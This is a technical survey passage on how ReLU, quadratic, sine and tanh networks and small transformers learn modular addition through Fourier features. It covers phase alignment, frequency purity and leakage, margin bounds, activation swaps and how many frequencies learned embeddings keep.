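A neuron can also stay active without becoming pure. This happens if w(0) starts clearly above the other output weights and the activation on (0, 0) is large enough. Training then raises both, and the neuron memorises that 0 + 0 = 0. As u(0) grows, the neuron also comes close to being active on pairs such as (0, 3). Activation on these pairs would favour the wrong answer 0, so the gradient immediately brings it back to zero.

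The neuron thus stays active only on (0, 0), and its weights grow without limit. Their direction converges, again with a fraction 2/(p − 1) of the energy at each frequency. The loss goes to zero on (0, 0) but is ln p on every other pair. For p = 7, the average loss approaches 1.906, only slightly less than the 1.946 of a network that gives all answers equal scores.

All these constructions need an activation that is exactly zero over a range of inputs. Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), is positive everywhere, so every input always contributes to the gradient, and Memana leaves this case open. The result for smooth activations in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* does not cover softplus, because it assumes that the activation is zero at zero. That result is also consistent with the failure of the smoothed ReLUs, because all their derivatives vanish at zero and they therefore lack the x² term it requires.

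### From one neuron to a wide network

A single neuron cannot solve modular addition. Its scores on the inputs that activate it are all positive multiples of the same list w, so it gives the same answer to all of them. The theorems about wide networks do not apply to it. The margin theorem requires many more neurons and does not describe training, and Lyu and Li's result requires every training answer to be correct, which a single neuron never achieves.

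The calculation does apply to individual neurons of a wide network early in training. While all scores are small, each neuron evolves almost independently of the others, and the conserved quantity does not depend on π. A wide ReLU network with small starting weights can therefore contain dead neurons with mixed frequencies. These neurons barely affect the network's answers because they add nothing to the scores, and with weight decay their weights shrink towards zero. But any theorem about the purity of ReLU neurons must exclude them.

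### Leakage into multiples of a frequency

Live ReLU neurons do not stay exactly pure either. He and colleagues trained a ReLU network for p = 23 in which each neuron started with a single frequency. The phases aligned quickly and the main waves grew, but a little energy leaked into multiples of each neuron's frequency. After 30,000 steps, a neuron that had started at frequency 1 had small values at frequencies 3 and 5 in its input list and at 2 and 3 in its output list. (For larger frequencies the multiples wrap around. With p = 113, twice 50 is 100, which is the same wave as frequency 13.)

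Their Proposition 6.3 describes which multiples a single gradient step excites when p is large. In its printed form, it contradicts the experiment. The proposition assigns the restriction to odd multiples to the output weights, whereas in the trained network it held for the input weights. The calculation is short enough to repeat. It uses a neuron with aligned phases,

u(a) = cos(ωa + φ), v(b) = cos(ωb + ψ), w(c) = cos(ωc + φ + ψ), with ω = 2πk/p,

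and assumes that all scores are small, so that the gradient comes from the average margin. Let α = ωa + φ and β = ωb + ψ be the two input angles.

For the output weight w(c), the gradient is proportional to the neuron's total activation over the p pairs with a + b = c, minus the average of this total over all c. The x/2 part of ReLU adds up to zero over these pairs, and the |x|/2 part factorises:

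|cos α + cos β| = 2 · |cos((α + β)/2)| · |cos((α − β)/2)|.

When c is fixed, so is the first factor. The second runs through the same set of values for every c, so its sum is a constant. With θ = ωc + φ + ψ, the gradient is therefore proportional to |cos(θ/2)| minus its mean, where

|cos(θ/2)| = 2/π + (4/π) · (cos θ/3 − cos 2θ/15 + cos 3θ/35 − …).

This contains every multiple of the neuron's frequency. The second multiple has 1/5 of the amplitude of the main wave.

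For the input weight u(a), the gradient is proportional to the sum of w(a + b) = cos(α + β) over those b for which the neuron is active, meaning cos β > −cos α. As p grows, these angles β fill an arc centred on zero, and integrating over the arc gives a multiple of

cos α · |sin α| = (4/π) · (cos α/3 − cos 3α/5 − cos 5α/21 − …).

Only odd multiples appear. The third has 3/5 of the main amplitude and the fifth has 1/7. The restriction to odd multiples thus applies to the input weights, as in the experiment and in the proof in He and colleagues' appendix.

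| Multiple of the neuron's frequency | Amplitude in the input gradient | Amplitude in the output gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 3/5 | 3/35 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/21 |
| 5 | 1/7 | 1/33 |

The dominant frequency's share is 0.95 in the output gradient but only 0.72 in the input gradient. The weights stay purer than their gradients because they already contain the original wave. For example, if the main wave of an input list doubled while the gradient kept its shape, the list would have a share of 0.91. In practice the gradient changes as soon as other frequencies are present, so the calculation gives the direction in which a pure neuron starts to change, not the final amount of leakage.

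That direction pushes the cosine toward a square wave. At the peak of the input wave, the neuron is active for practically every b, so the positive and negative values of w cancel and the gradient is zero. The peaks therefore stay where they are while the sides of the wave grow.

Phase alignment carries over from quadratic activation to ReLU better than purity does. If the input phases are φ and ψ and the output phase is χ, the misalignment is D = φ + ψ − χ. At the neuron's own frequency, the output gradient has phase φ + ψ whatever χ is, so it turns the output wave towards alignment. The input gradient turns φ and ψ in the direction that reduces D, at a rate proportional to sin D. For pure waves and large p, aligned phases are therefore stable under ReLU, as they are under quadratic activation.

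### Cosine weights still solve the task

Despite these extra multiples, a wide ReLU network of cosine neurons with random input phases and aligned output phases solves the task, by Proposition 3 of *Probability-Signature Dynamics*. The proof takes one neuron of frequency k and averages its score for an answer c over the two input phases. The factorisation from the leakage calculation applies again. With the inputs a and b fixed, θ = α + β is now a random angle, and the average becomes that of

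(2/π) · |cos(θ/2)| · cos(θ + 2πk(c − a − b)/p).

Of the series for |cos(θ/2)|, only the cos θ term survives the averaging, which leaves

(4/(3π²)) · cos(2πk(c − a − b)/p).

This is largest at the correct answer, where it is about 0.135. A quadratic neuron with the same weights averages 0.5 there. The other multiples have phases that vary across neurons, so they cancel in a wide network.

To bound the remaining noise, the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded independent quantities strays from its expected value. For a given input pair and M neurons, the probability of a wrong answer is at most

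2p · exp(−MΔ²/72), where Δ = (4/(3π²)) · (1 − cos(2π/p)).

Taken literally, the bound requires about 200,000 neurons for p = 7 and 17 billion for p = 113 to bring the probability of error on a given pair below 1%. It is so weak because it allows for all the neurons sharing one frequency, in which case the closest wrong answers score almost as well as the correct one.

Using every frequency greatly improves the result. If the neurons are divided equally among the 56 frequencies for p = 113, the correct answer leads every wrong answer by 0.136 on average, and the same inequality requires only about 39,000 neurons. Using every frequency therefore helps with ReLU too, although this argument does not show that a trained network must do so.

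### Sine networks and longer sums

The choice of activation can also affect which weights suit the task. In *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, Huang and Li (2025) compare ReLU and sine networks on sums of m numbers modulo p, where each neuron applies the same list of weights to all m inputs. They prove that a sine network needs only two neurons for any fixed m.

One way to build such a network is to give the first neuron the input weights 2πa/p and the second the weights 2πa/p + π/(2m). If the inputs add up to S, the first neuron outputs sin(2πS/p). The second adds m offsets of π/(2m), or a quarter turn in total, so it outputs cos(2πS/p). With output weights sin(2πc/p) and cos(2πc/p), the score of answer c is

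sin(2πS/p) · sin(2πc/p) + cos(2πS/p) · cos(2πc/p) = cos(2π(S − c)/p),

which is largest at the correct answer. If the neurons have bias terms, the second can get its quarter turn from the bias, and the same two neurons then work for every m.

This network computes with a single frequency, but its input weights rise linearly from 0 to almost 2π rather than following a cosine. For p = 113, such weights have a dominant-frequency share of only 0.61. The periodicity comes from the activation. So the task alone does not imply that a neuron's input weights are cosines, even in networks that solve it by adding angles.

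ReLU networks, by contrast, need more neurons for longer sums. Huang and Li prove that a bias-free ReLU network needs at least (m − p)/(p + 2) neurons to answer every sum of m numbers modulo p correctly. For p = 7 and m = 1,000, it needs at least 111 neurons.

A simple argument gives a bound of the same order. Suppose the inputs contain only zeros and ones, and the number of ones increases from 0 to m. Each neuron's activation is then linear except for at most one kink. Between neighboring kinks, every answer's score changes linearly, so each answer can have the highest score on only one interval. But the correct answer repeats every p steps, with other answers in between, so each stretch between kinks can contain at most p of the sums. The number of kinks, and therefore of neurons, must grow roughly like m/p.

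A bias-free ReLU network also fails if it has to add two numbers on some inputs and three on others. Because it is homogeneous, the input 1 + 1 + 1 gives exactly 1.5 times the scores of 1 + 1, so the network gives the same answer to both. Huang and Li prove that this failure occurs for any two input lengths that leave different remainders when divided by p.

They also find that their sine networks have large normalized margins, while the margins of the best known ReLU solutions shrink exponentially with m. This comparison covers only particular solutions, uses a different norm for each activation, and does not rule out ReLU solutions with larger margins. None of these results separates the two activations for sums of two numbers (m = 2), where the lower bound on width is not positive and the problem of mixed lengths does not arise.

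### Fourier structure that grows during training

In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Akash Kumar and Karthik Sankaranarayanan prove results about training ReLU networks on part of the addition table. They track what they call the Fourier fraction. To compute it, they subtract each neuron's mean activation over all input pairs, then measure what share of the remaining energy depends only on a + b.

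The Fourier fraction does not measure purity. Even the largest-margin quadratic network has a fraction of only 2/5, because of the unwanted terms in a − b, 2a and 2b. The fraction also hardly distinguishes a pure neuron from one with many extra frequencies. For a ReLU neuron with pure cosines of equal amplitude in its input lists, the formulas above give 0.114 when p is large. With square waves instead, the value is 0.111.

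The training method is also unusual. Each hidden-layer update keeps the singular vectors of the gradient matrix, makes all its nonzero singular values equal, and scales the result to length 1. The output-layer update only scales the gradient to length 1. Every step therefore has a fixed length, however small the gradient, so the weights can keep moving when the loss is almost flat.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan prove two theorems that hold for specially constructed starting weights and any starting weights close enough to them. Theorem 4.1 assumes p ≥ 101 and trains on the pairs for which b − a is a nonzero square modulo p, which is just under half the table. It requires at least p(p² + 3)/2 neurons, or 515,302 for p = 101. Throughout the period it covers, the network answers every training pair correctly and the loss stays within 0.0201 of ln p, while accuracy on the held-out pairs goes from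 zero to 100% and the Fourier fraction rises by more than 0.0998.

The construction has three groups of neurons. The first already solves the task by a small margin at the start of training. The second has output weights of zero and activations with no part that depends only on a + b. The third is active only on held-out pairs and gives wrong answers there. During training, the second and third groups decay while the first barely changes. Held-out accuracy rises because the third group decays. The Fourier fraction rises mainly because energy without Fourier structure disappears, not because new structure grows.

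Theorem 4.2 uses a random training set that includes each pair with probability 4/5. The loss can stay near any chosen positive level while the Fourier fraction increases at every update. But the total guaranteed increase is only 1/(24(3p + 1)), the network has p²(p − 1)² neurons, and p must exceed an unspecified threshold. The starting weights depend on the training set.

In this theorem, the network becomes accurate on held-out pairs only at the last update. A new output layer, fitted to the same hidden activations by regularized least squares on the training pairs, is accurate from the first update on. The hidden layer can therefore contain usable information well before the network's own output layer uses it. Neither theorem shows that training from random weights reaches the constructed starting regions.

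Kumar and Sankaranarayanan do start their experiments from random weights. They trained 20 networks with 512 neurons each on 80% of the table for p = 31, and chose in advance to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000. In all 20 runs, every training answer was correct throughout this period and the loss varied by less than 8%. Held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4%. A refitted output layer reached 90% by update 6,500 in every run, at least 3,000 updates before the network itself did.

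The Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to between 0.115 and 0.116, which is close to both the 0.114 of pure cosine neurons and the 0.111 of square waves. The runs therefore show that ReLU networks develop activations that depend on a + b, but not how many frequencies each neuron contains.

A flat loss with rising held-out accuracy was harder to obtain for larger primes. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained ten more networks for each of five primes and applied a stricter test. To pass, a run had to get every training answer right at each check around the peak of the loss and finish with a held-out accuracy of at least 99%. Nine runs passed for p = 23 and four for p = 31, but none passed for p = 47, 61 or 101, where some training answers stayed wrong.

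## Experiments that change the activation

Morwani and colleagues also trained a ReLU network on addition modulo 71, using 500 neurons and gradient descent on cross-entropy, as they did for their quadratic network. The dominant-frequency share of its input lists clustered around 0.9, compared with almost exactly 1 in the quadratic network. Both networks used all 35 frequencies about equally often.

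However, the two runs also had different penalties, L2,3 for the quadratic network and ordinary L2 for the ReLU network, both of strength 10⁻⁴. This pairing makes sense for the theory because each penalty matches its network's homogeneity degree, but it means that either the activation or the penalty could have lowered the share.

He and colleagues compared two runs that differed only in activation. Both used 512 neurons, p = 23, the full table and cross-entropy, and started each neuron with a single frequency. With quadratic activation, all other frequencies stayed at zero. With ReLU, the neurons also picked up multiples of their starting frequency, as the previous section described. ReLU alone is therefore enough to make neurons somewhat less pure, but because these runs started from pure neurons, they provide little evidence about how pure neurons would become from a random start.

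### The shape of a ReLU neuron's weights

A share of 0.9 is compatible with several shapes. A square wave, which jumps between +1 and −1, has the Fourier series

(4/π) · (cos x − cos 3x/3 + cos 5x/5 − …).

A square wave that alternates between 1 and −1 has an average energy of 1. Its main wave holds (4/π)²/2 = 8/π² of that energy, so its dominant-frequency share is about 0.81. A square wave cut off after the third multiple of its main frequency has a share of exactly 0.9, but so does a cosine with a tenth of its energy in random noise.

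In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks with 256 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 97, using 30% of the table. Training used cross-entropy and AdamW with a weight decay of 1.0, and was repeated with 15 random seeds. Most input lists looked like square waves, with weights close to one of two levels and intermediate values only where the wave changes sign.

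Swaroop first separated neurons with a clear frequency from the others by their periodicity score, which is the largest Fourier coefficient of a list divided by the average size of all its non-constant coefficients. For p = 97, random lists score 2 to 3, an exact square wave about 16 and a pure cosine 48. Roughly nine in ten neurons scored above 7.5, and Swaroop calls these "structured". Setting the outputs of the rest to zero changed accuracy by only 0.0004 on average.

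Two further measurements describe the shape:

- The fraction of a list's weights within 10% of its upper or lower level was 0.68 on average. It would be 1 for a square wave and about 0.30 for a pure cosine.
- The third and fifth multiples of the main frequency had on average up to 0.22 and 0.07 of its amplitude, compared with 0.33 and 0.20 in an exact square wave. Other multiples had 0.04 to 0.06.

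The weights are thus somewhere between a cosine and a square wave. These amplitudes give a share of 0.95 if only the third and fifth multiples are counted, and 0.86 if each of the other 45 frequencies also has 5% of the main amplitude. Morwani and colleagues' value of 0.9 falls between the two, so their ReLU neurons may well have had the same shape.

Swaroop also reports a statistical test in favour of square waves, with p-values below 10⁻⁵ for every seed. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test compares structured neurons with unstructured ones, rather than directly testing whether a square wave fits the structured neurons better than a cosine does.

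By contrast, He et al. describe the input lists of their ReLU networks for p = 23 as almost perfect cosines, even when the starting weights were fully random. Their networks used the same list for both inputs and trained on the full table. No experiment has isolated which difference matters.

### Why ReLU favours flattened waves

To see which shape works better, Swaroop built networks for p = 97 from scratch, with random input phases and exactly aligned output phases. The table gives their average accuracy over 40 random seeds.

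| Input and output waves | ReLU, 64 neurons | ReLU, 256 neurons | Quadratic, 64 neurons | Quadratic, 256 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, cosine | 36.5% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 100.0% |
| Square, cosine | 44.5% | 98.5% | 80.2% | 100.0% |
| Square, square | 33.1% | 93.8% | 65.4% | 99.9% |

Square input waves help with ReLU and hurt with quadratic activation. Square output waves hurt with both.

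With all amplitudes equal to 1, a ReLU neuron with square-wave inputs and a cosine output contributes 0.203 to the correct answer on average, compared with 0.135 for a neuron made only of cosines. Part of this advantage arises because a square wave has twice the energy of a cosine with the same amplitude. When both neurons have the same total squared weight, divided optimally between inputs and outputs, the neuron with square-wave inputs still contributes 3/(2√2) times as much, or about 6% more.

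For large p, a pure cosine therefore does not give a ReLU neuron of fixed ordinary length its largest average margin. This is the opposite of the result for quadratic neurons, and it is a reason to expect weight decay to flatten the waves. An exact square wave isn't the best shape either, because shrinking the weights near a sign change reduces the sum of their squares with almost no loss of useful output. This is consistent with the intermediate values that Swaroop found near sign changes.

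### Phases from networks that fail

Phase alignment held much more precisely than purity. In every structured neuron, all three lists had the same dominant frequency. The output phase matched the sum of the input phases with a circular correlation of 0.9986, where 1 means perfect agreement.

Swaroop then replaced between 5% and 30% of the training labels with wrong answers. At 30%, accuracy on held-out pairs fell to 0.40%, below the 1.03% expected from guessing. Fewer neurons were structured, but the phase correlation among those that were stayed at 0.996 or higher at every noise level.

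Swaroop rebuilt each network from these phases to test whether they were enough to solve the task. This involved extracting each neuron's dominant input frequency and three phases, replacing the weights with ideal waves of amplitude 1, and setting all biases to zero.

| Source of the phases | Original accuracy | Rebuilt, cosine inputs | Rebuilt, square inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, end of training | 99.98% | 99.96% | 99.92% |
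| 30% wrong labels, end of training | 0.40% | 94.3% | 95.8% |
| Correct labels, just after memorising | 0.00% | 81.0% | 85.2% |
| Random input phases, aligned outputs | – | 97.9% | 98.5% |

The last row comes from the networks built from scratch and helps interpret the 95.8%. Rebuilding makes every neuron pure and equally large, so it removes whatever made the original network fail. A network with random phases scores slightly above 95.8%, provided that its output phases are aligned. The 95.8% therefore mainly measures how much alignment, and how even a spread of frequencies, remained despite the wrong labels, and it doesn't measure purity. Rebuilding alone doesn't produce this accuracy, since applying it to random weights gives only chance accuracy.

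When rebuilt, the networks trained on correct labels also do better than networks rebuilt with random phases. Training evidently arranges the phases so that the unwanted terms cancel more completely.

The third row shows that alignment comes early, and Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm already in the weights. In a check with three seeds, however, no ReLU neuron was structured at this point, so alignment was well under way before single frequencies stood out. This order agrees with the equations for small weights, where aligning the phases takes much less growth than separating the frequencies. The learned amplitudes and biases were not yet suitable either. When Swaroop kept them in the rebuilt networks, accuracy just after memorising dropped from 85.2% to 55.2%.

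### Swapping the activation after training

He and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 512 neurons on the full table for p = 23, using AdamW and cross-entropy. They then replaced ReLU with other activation functions and evaluated the network without changing its weights.

| Activation at test time | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 100% |
| \|x\| | 0.000 | 100% |
| x² | 0.000 | 100% |
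| x⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 100% |
| x⁸ | 0.051 | 100% |
| ln(1 + e²ˣ) | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 100% |
| eˣ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% |
| x | 4.246 | 4.1% |
| x³ | 3.891 | 3.6% |

With x or x³ as the activation, the network does no better than guessing, which would give 4.3%. Both are odd functions: σ(−x) = −σ(x). The other activations all have a nonzero even part, (σ(x) + σ(−x))/2, which for ReLU is |x|/2.

The even part matters because of how the phases are arranged. In this network, both inputs share a phase φ and the output phase is 2φ. Take a second neuron with input phase φ + 180°. Its input waves have the opposite sign, but its output phase is 2φ + 360°, so its output wave is the same. Together, the two neurons contribute

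(σ(x) + σ(−x)) · w(c),

and the odd part of σ cancels. When a wide network's phases are spread evenly, practically every neuron has such a partner.

The losses for the even powers also follow a pattern, which partly reflects how far the correct answer leads the wrong answers 2a and 2b. With evenly spread phases and frequencies, the peaks at 2a and 2b are 1/3 as high as the correct one for |x|, 1/2 for x², 2/3 for x⁴ and 4/5 for x⁸, so the lead shrinks as the power rises. The loss also depends on how swapping the activation changes the overall size of the scores.

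The experiment tests only weights trained with ReLU. These weights still work with x², but training with x² from the start might produce different weights or fail. A network may be able to learn the task with an activation that fails in the swap, as happens with tanh.

### Training with other activations

Swaroop also trained networks with four other activations, keeping the optimizer, the weight decay and everything else the same, and averaged each result over three seeds. SiLU, like GELU, is a smooth approximation of ReLU.

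| Activation | Structured neurons out of 256 | Weights near the two levels | Phase correlation | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 233 | 0.68 | 0.999 | 100.0% |
| GELU | 228 | 0.38 | 1.000 | 99.9% |
| SiLU | 242 | 0.40 | 0.999 | 99.4% |
| Quadratic (without dead neurons) | 81 | 0.27 | 1.000 | 99.6% |
| tanh | 251 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 99.6% |

Only ReLU produced nearly square waves, and its third multiple was much stronger than any other activation's. The penalty was the same in every run, so the near-square shape comes from the activation.

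The quadratic networks were not exactly pure, however. About 47% of their neurons had near-zero input weights, and only 81 of the remaining 136 or so were structured. The reported averages imply that the structured neurons had a mean periodicity score of at most 24, half that of a pure cosine. Faint noise lowers this score sharply, so their dominant-frequency shares may still have been high. For example, if each of the other 47 frequencies has 3% of the main amplitude, the score drops to 20 but the share is still 0.96. These runs used ordinary weight decay and 30% of the table, whereas the theorem behind exact purity requires the L2,3 norm and the full table.

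The tanh network learned the task even though tanh is an odd function, which seems to contradict the even-part argument. Its output phase was either the sum of the input phases or half a turn away from it. This seems to contradict phase alignment, because the phase correlation was close to zero and networks rebuilt from the phases scored only about 1%, but the correlation rose to 0.967 when Swaroop treated the two cases as equal.

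Swaroop leaves the explanation open, but biases probably account for it. With a nonzero bias b, tanh(x + b) is no longer odd in x, and its x² term has the opposite sign to b. As in the theory for smooth activations, a negative x² term shifts the output phase by half a turn. Neurons with negative biases would then be aligned, and those with positive biases would be half a turn off. The rebuilt networks fail because the procedure sets all biases to zero, which makes the activation odd again.

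### ReLU neurons as numerical integration

In ReLU networks, alignment explains how the outputs of many imperfect neurons add up to a correct answer. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked this out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* for a transformer with 512 ReLU neurons and p = 59. They fixed its attention to weight both inputs equally, which makes the transformer almost equivalent to the network with one hidden layer and shared input weights. They trained it on 80% of the addition table with cross-entropy loss and AdamW, using a weight decay of 0.01.

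For a neuron with frequency k and input phase φ, write ω for 2πk/p. By the factorisation from the leakage calculation, its two input waves add up to

2 · cos(ω(a−b)/2) · cos(ω(a+b)/2 + φ).

The first cosine is the same for all neurons with this frequency. The second depends on a + b and on the neuron's phase. If the output phase is 2φ and the phases cover the circle evenly, adding up the neurons approximates an integral over a full turn:

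∫ ReLU(cos(ω(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(ω(a+b−c)).

Each neuron acts as one rectangle under this curve. The neuron's phase determines the rectangle's position, and the size of the neuron's weights determines its width.

In the main model, the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase. The sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. Yip and colleagues derived an upper bound on this error directly from the weights, without running the network on every input. The bound is between 48% and 70%, which is much larger than the true error but small enough to guarantee that the integral describes part of what the neurons compute.

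They repeated the analysis on models from 151 random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron except those whose largest component was constant had the same dominant frequency in its input and output weights. In 78 of those 100, doubling the input phase predicted the output phase well at every frequency the model used. Most models relied on only three to five of the 29 frequencies, so full coverage failed. ReLU alone can't explain this, because the ReLU networks of Morwani and colleagues and of Swaroop used all frequencies about equally.

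### A useful impurity

The integral leaves a common factor, |cos(ω(a−b)/2)|, which is close to zero for some input pairs. The signal at that frequency almost disappears there. But the plain formula cos(ω(a+b−c)) explained 98% of the variance in the main model's scores, compared with 86% for the formula with this factor.

Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a second frequency in each neuron. In about 84% of neurons across the seeds, the second-strongest input frequency was twice the main one, with a phase of 2φ + 180°. It contributes most to the scores where the main signal is weakest.

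The x/2 part of ReLU supplies this correction. When Yip and colleagues kept only the |x|/2 part, the formula with the unwanted factor explained 99% of the variance. The x/2 part normally cancels between neurons whose phases differ by half a turn, but a wave at twice the frequency has the same sign in both neurons, so its contribution remains. This contribution, averaged over the phases, lowers the scores of exactly the two wrong answers that have secondary peaks, 2a and 2b.

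To leading order, the second wave cancels these peaks when its amplitude is 16/(9π²), or about 18%, of the main wave's amplitude. The neuron's dominant-frequency share is then 0.97. This estimate fits the main model well, where the strongest frequency explained more than 96% of the variance in the inputs to most neurons.

The leakage calculation gives only odd multiples in the input weights, so the second multiple cannot come from it. But it covers only the first step away from a pure neuron, while the scores are still small. In Swaroop's networks, the two inputs have separate lists and independent phases, so the peaks at 2a and 2b average out without any correction. This may be why Swaroop found a strong third multiple instead of a second.

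### Unstable training with quadratic activation

Most of the theorems use quadratic activation, but He and colleagues found it harder to train with than ReLU because a few well-aligned neurons outgrow the rest.

This imbalance comes from the same growth law that lets one frequency dominate within a neuron. While the scores are small, the amplitude m of an aligned quadratic neuron grows at a rate proportional to m², so if one neuron is 5% larger than another, its percentage lead increases. An aligned ReLU neuron grows at a rate proportional to m, so the lead stays at 5%.

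He and colleagues suggest normalized or spherical gradient descent as a remedy. Normalized gradient descent divides each step by the length of the gradient, which prevents sudden large steps. But if it uses a single length for the whole network, it mainly changes the speed of training and leaves the race between neurons unchanged. Spherical gradient descent, which the theorem for general groups uses, prevents the race by fixing the length of each neuron's weights. AdamW rescales each weight's step separately, and Swaroop's quadratic networks reached 99.6% with it, although nearly half their neurons died out.

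### Sine networks

Huang and Li trained sine and ReLU networks with the same architecture, data and training budget. They used cross-entropy loss with AdamW and with Muon, an optimizer that evens out the singular values of each update. The sine networks were consistently more accurate on unseen sums, whether they were small or had more neurons than they needed. In the large networks, higher test accuracy accompanied larger normalized margins.

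The difference was greatest for sums longer than any in training. Sine networks stayed almost perfectly accurate far beyond the training lengths, while the accuracy of ReLU networks fell to chance. This agrees with Huang and Li's proof that a bias-free ReLU network cannot handle two lengths with different remainders modulo p. Transformers with sine activation also needed fewer examples than those with ReLU or GELU.

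These accuracy and margin results show that cosine-like weights combined with ReLU are a common outcome of training but not the most effective way to add angles.

### What survives a change of activation

Phase alignment still holds almost exactly with ReLU, GELU and SiLU, and with tanh it holds up to a shift of half a turn. With all four activations, each neuron still has a single dominant frequency, at least among the neurons that matter for the answer.

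Purity is no longer exact with ReLU. The energy outside the main frequency is partly noise, but some of it is useful. Flattened input waves give a stronger signal for the same squared weight, and a wave at twice the main frequency suppresses wrong answers when the inputs share their weights. Full coverage occurs with both quadratic and ReLU activations but not in the transformers of Yip and colleagues, so it depends on something other than the activation. All these experiments use modular addition, so they do not test the prediction of rank-one coefficients.

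## Experiments and observations that change width and depth

A network can have enough neurons for every frequency and still use only a few. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 has 512 neurons, more than the 448 that the margin theorem requires. If each neuron had been assigned one of the 56 frequencies at random, the chance that any frequency would be left out would have been under 1%. Yet the network used only frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing any one of these from the scores raised the loss considerably, while keeping only these five lowered it by 70%.

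Most of its neurons still had one dominant frequency. For 433 of the 512 (84.6%), a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. The output weights of these neurons contained almost only that same frequency. Replacing all of these neurons' activations with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

Nanda and colleagues also varied the set-up, and coverage stayed low:

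- Four other random seeds gave three or four frequencies.
- Training on 40% to 90% of the table gave two to five. The smallest number came from a run with 80% of the table, so missing pairs do not explain the low coverage.
- Transformers with two layers used three to five.
- Changing the modulus to 53 gave three or four, and changing it to 109 gave four or five.

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, found equally few frequencies in networks without attention. But the ReLU network with 512 neurons that He and colleagues trained on addition modulo 23 used all 11 frequencies, and the networks of Morwani and colleagues used all 35 for p = 71. The table lists these results alongside those for the transformers of Yip and colleagues.

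| Network | Inputs | Possible frequencies | Frequencies used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, p = 113, 512 neurons | Learned embedding | 56 | 3 to 5 |
| Transformer with fixed attention, p = 59, 512 neurons | Learned embedding | 29 | Usually 3 to 5 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 neurons, p = 59 | Learned embedding | 29 | 3 to 5 |
| One hidden layer, p = 71, 500 neurons | One-hot | 35 | 35 |
| One hidden layer, p = 23, 512 neurons | One-hot | 11 | 11 |

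### Learned embeddings and extra layers

In the theorems, each neuron has its own input weight for every number. A learned embedding is a shared table that assigns each number a vector, often with 128 entries, and every neuron takes that vector as input.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) tested this difference in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. With one-hot inputs and one hidden layer, their networks learned all of the roughly n/2 distinct frequencies for modulus n. Adding either a learned embedding or a second hidden layer cut the number to a handful. The number then grew roughly like log n across prime and composite moduli of very different sizes.

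McCracken and colleagues leave the cause open, but weight decay is one possible explanation for the embedding's effect. Let the input lists of all neurons be the columns of a matrix U. With one-hot inputs, weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared entries of U, so for a given sum the penalty is the same however many frequencies share it. With an embedding, U is the product of the embedding table E and a weight matrix M, and weight decay penalizes the squared entries of E and M instead. The smallest possible penalty for a given U is then twice the sum of its singular values.

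A frequency that many neurons use with different phases contributes two singular values, one for its cosine and one for its sine. If m frequencies share a fixed total of squared weight equally, the sum of the singular values grows like √m. The sum for all 56 frequencies is therefore √(56/5), or about 3.3, times the sum for five. This calculation concerns only the penalty on the input weights. It does not prove that training ends with few frequencies or apply to a second hidden layer, where an activation separates the two matrices.

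### Which frequencies survive

Since all neurons share the embedding, a frequency that disappears from it is lost to the whole network. Ding and colleagues tracked the embedding's frequencies in networks trained with strong weight decay. The random initial embedding contains every frequency at similar strength. During training, a few grow and the rest decay to almost zero.

Ding and colleagues fixed ten starting embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other weights and the training data. The stronger a frequency was at the start, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. They then changed the strength of a chosen frequency before training. It survived nearly every time when its strength was far above average and rarely when it was far below, so starting strength affects whether a frequency survives.

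However, initial strength does not fully determine which frequencies survive. Frequencies that grew faster (or shrank more slowly) in the first few steps also survived more often. A linear classifier that used both the strength and the early growth of a frequency correctly predicted whether it would survive in 83.8% of cases. In another experiment, Ding and colleagues made two frequencies clearly the strongest at the start and set all the others almost to zero. The strongest always survived, but training sometimes revived one of the near-zero frequencies instead of keeping the second strongest.

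This resembles the competition between frequencies in the small-weight theory, except that here the frequencies compete across the whole network rather than separately within each neuron, and they interact. A linear differential equation fitted the changes in their strengths well. In that equation, some pairs of frequencies promoted each other's growth and others hindered it.

The number of surviving frequencies rose as Ding and colleagues increased the length of the embedding vectors from 16 to 128, and also with p.

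### How many frequencies are enough

One frequency is enough in principle, but for large p the correct answer scores only slightly higher than some wrong ones. For p = 113, the cosine is 1 at the correct answer and 0.998 at the highest-scoring wrong answers. With frequency 14, those are the answers that are off by 8. The cosine of frequency 35 is −0.990 there, so adding the two frequencies removes the near-tie.

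McCracken and colleagues estimate how many frequencies it takes to remove all the near-ties. Suppose the score is a sum of m cosines of equal size with randomly chosen frequencies. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer leads every wrong one by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For ρ = 1/2 and δ = 0.156, the right-hand side is ln n, which is 4.7 for n = 113. Five frequencies therefore have an even chance of giving a lead of at least 0.78, or 0.156 per frequency, and eight frequencies give at least the same lead per frequency with a probability of 95%. The derivation replaces each cosine with a parabola, which slightly overstates the lead, so the formula gives an estimate rather than a guarantee.

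The estimate explains why five frequencies can work, but not why a network would use only five. With all 56 frequencies, the lead is about 1 per frequency, more than six times as large as with five. This agrees with the margin theorem, in which the best network uses every frequency.

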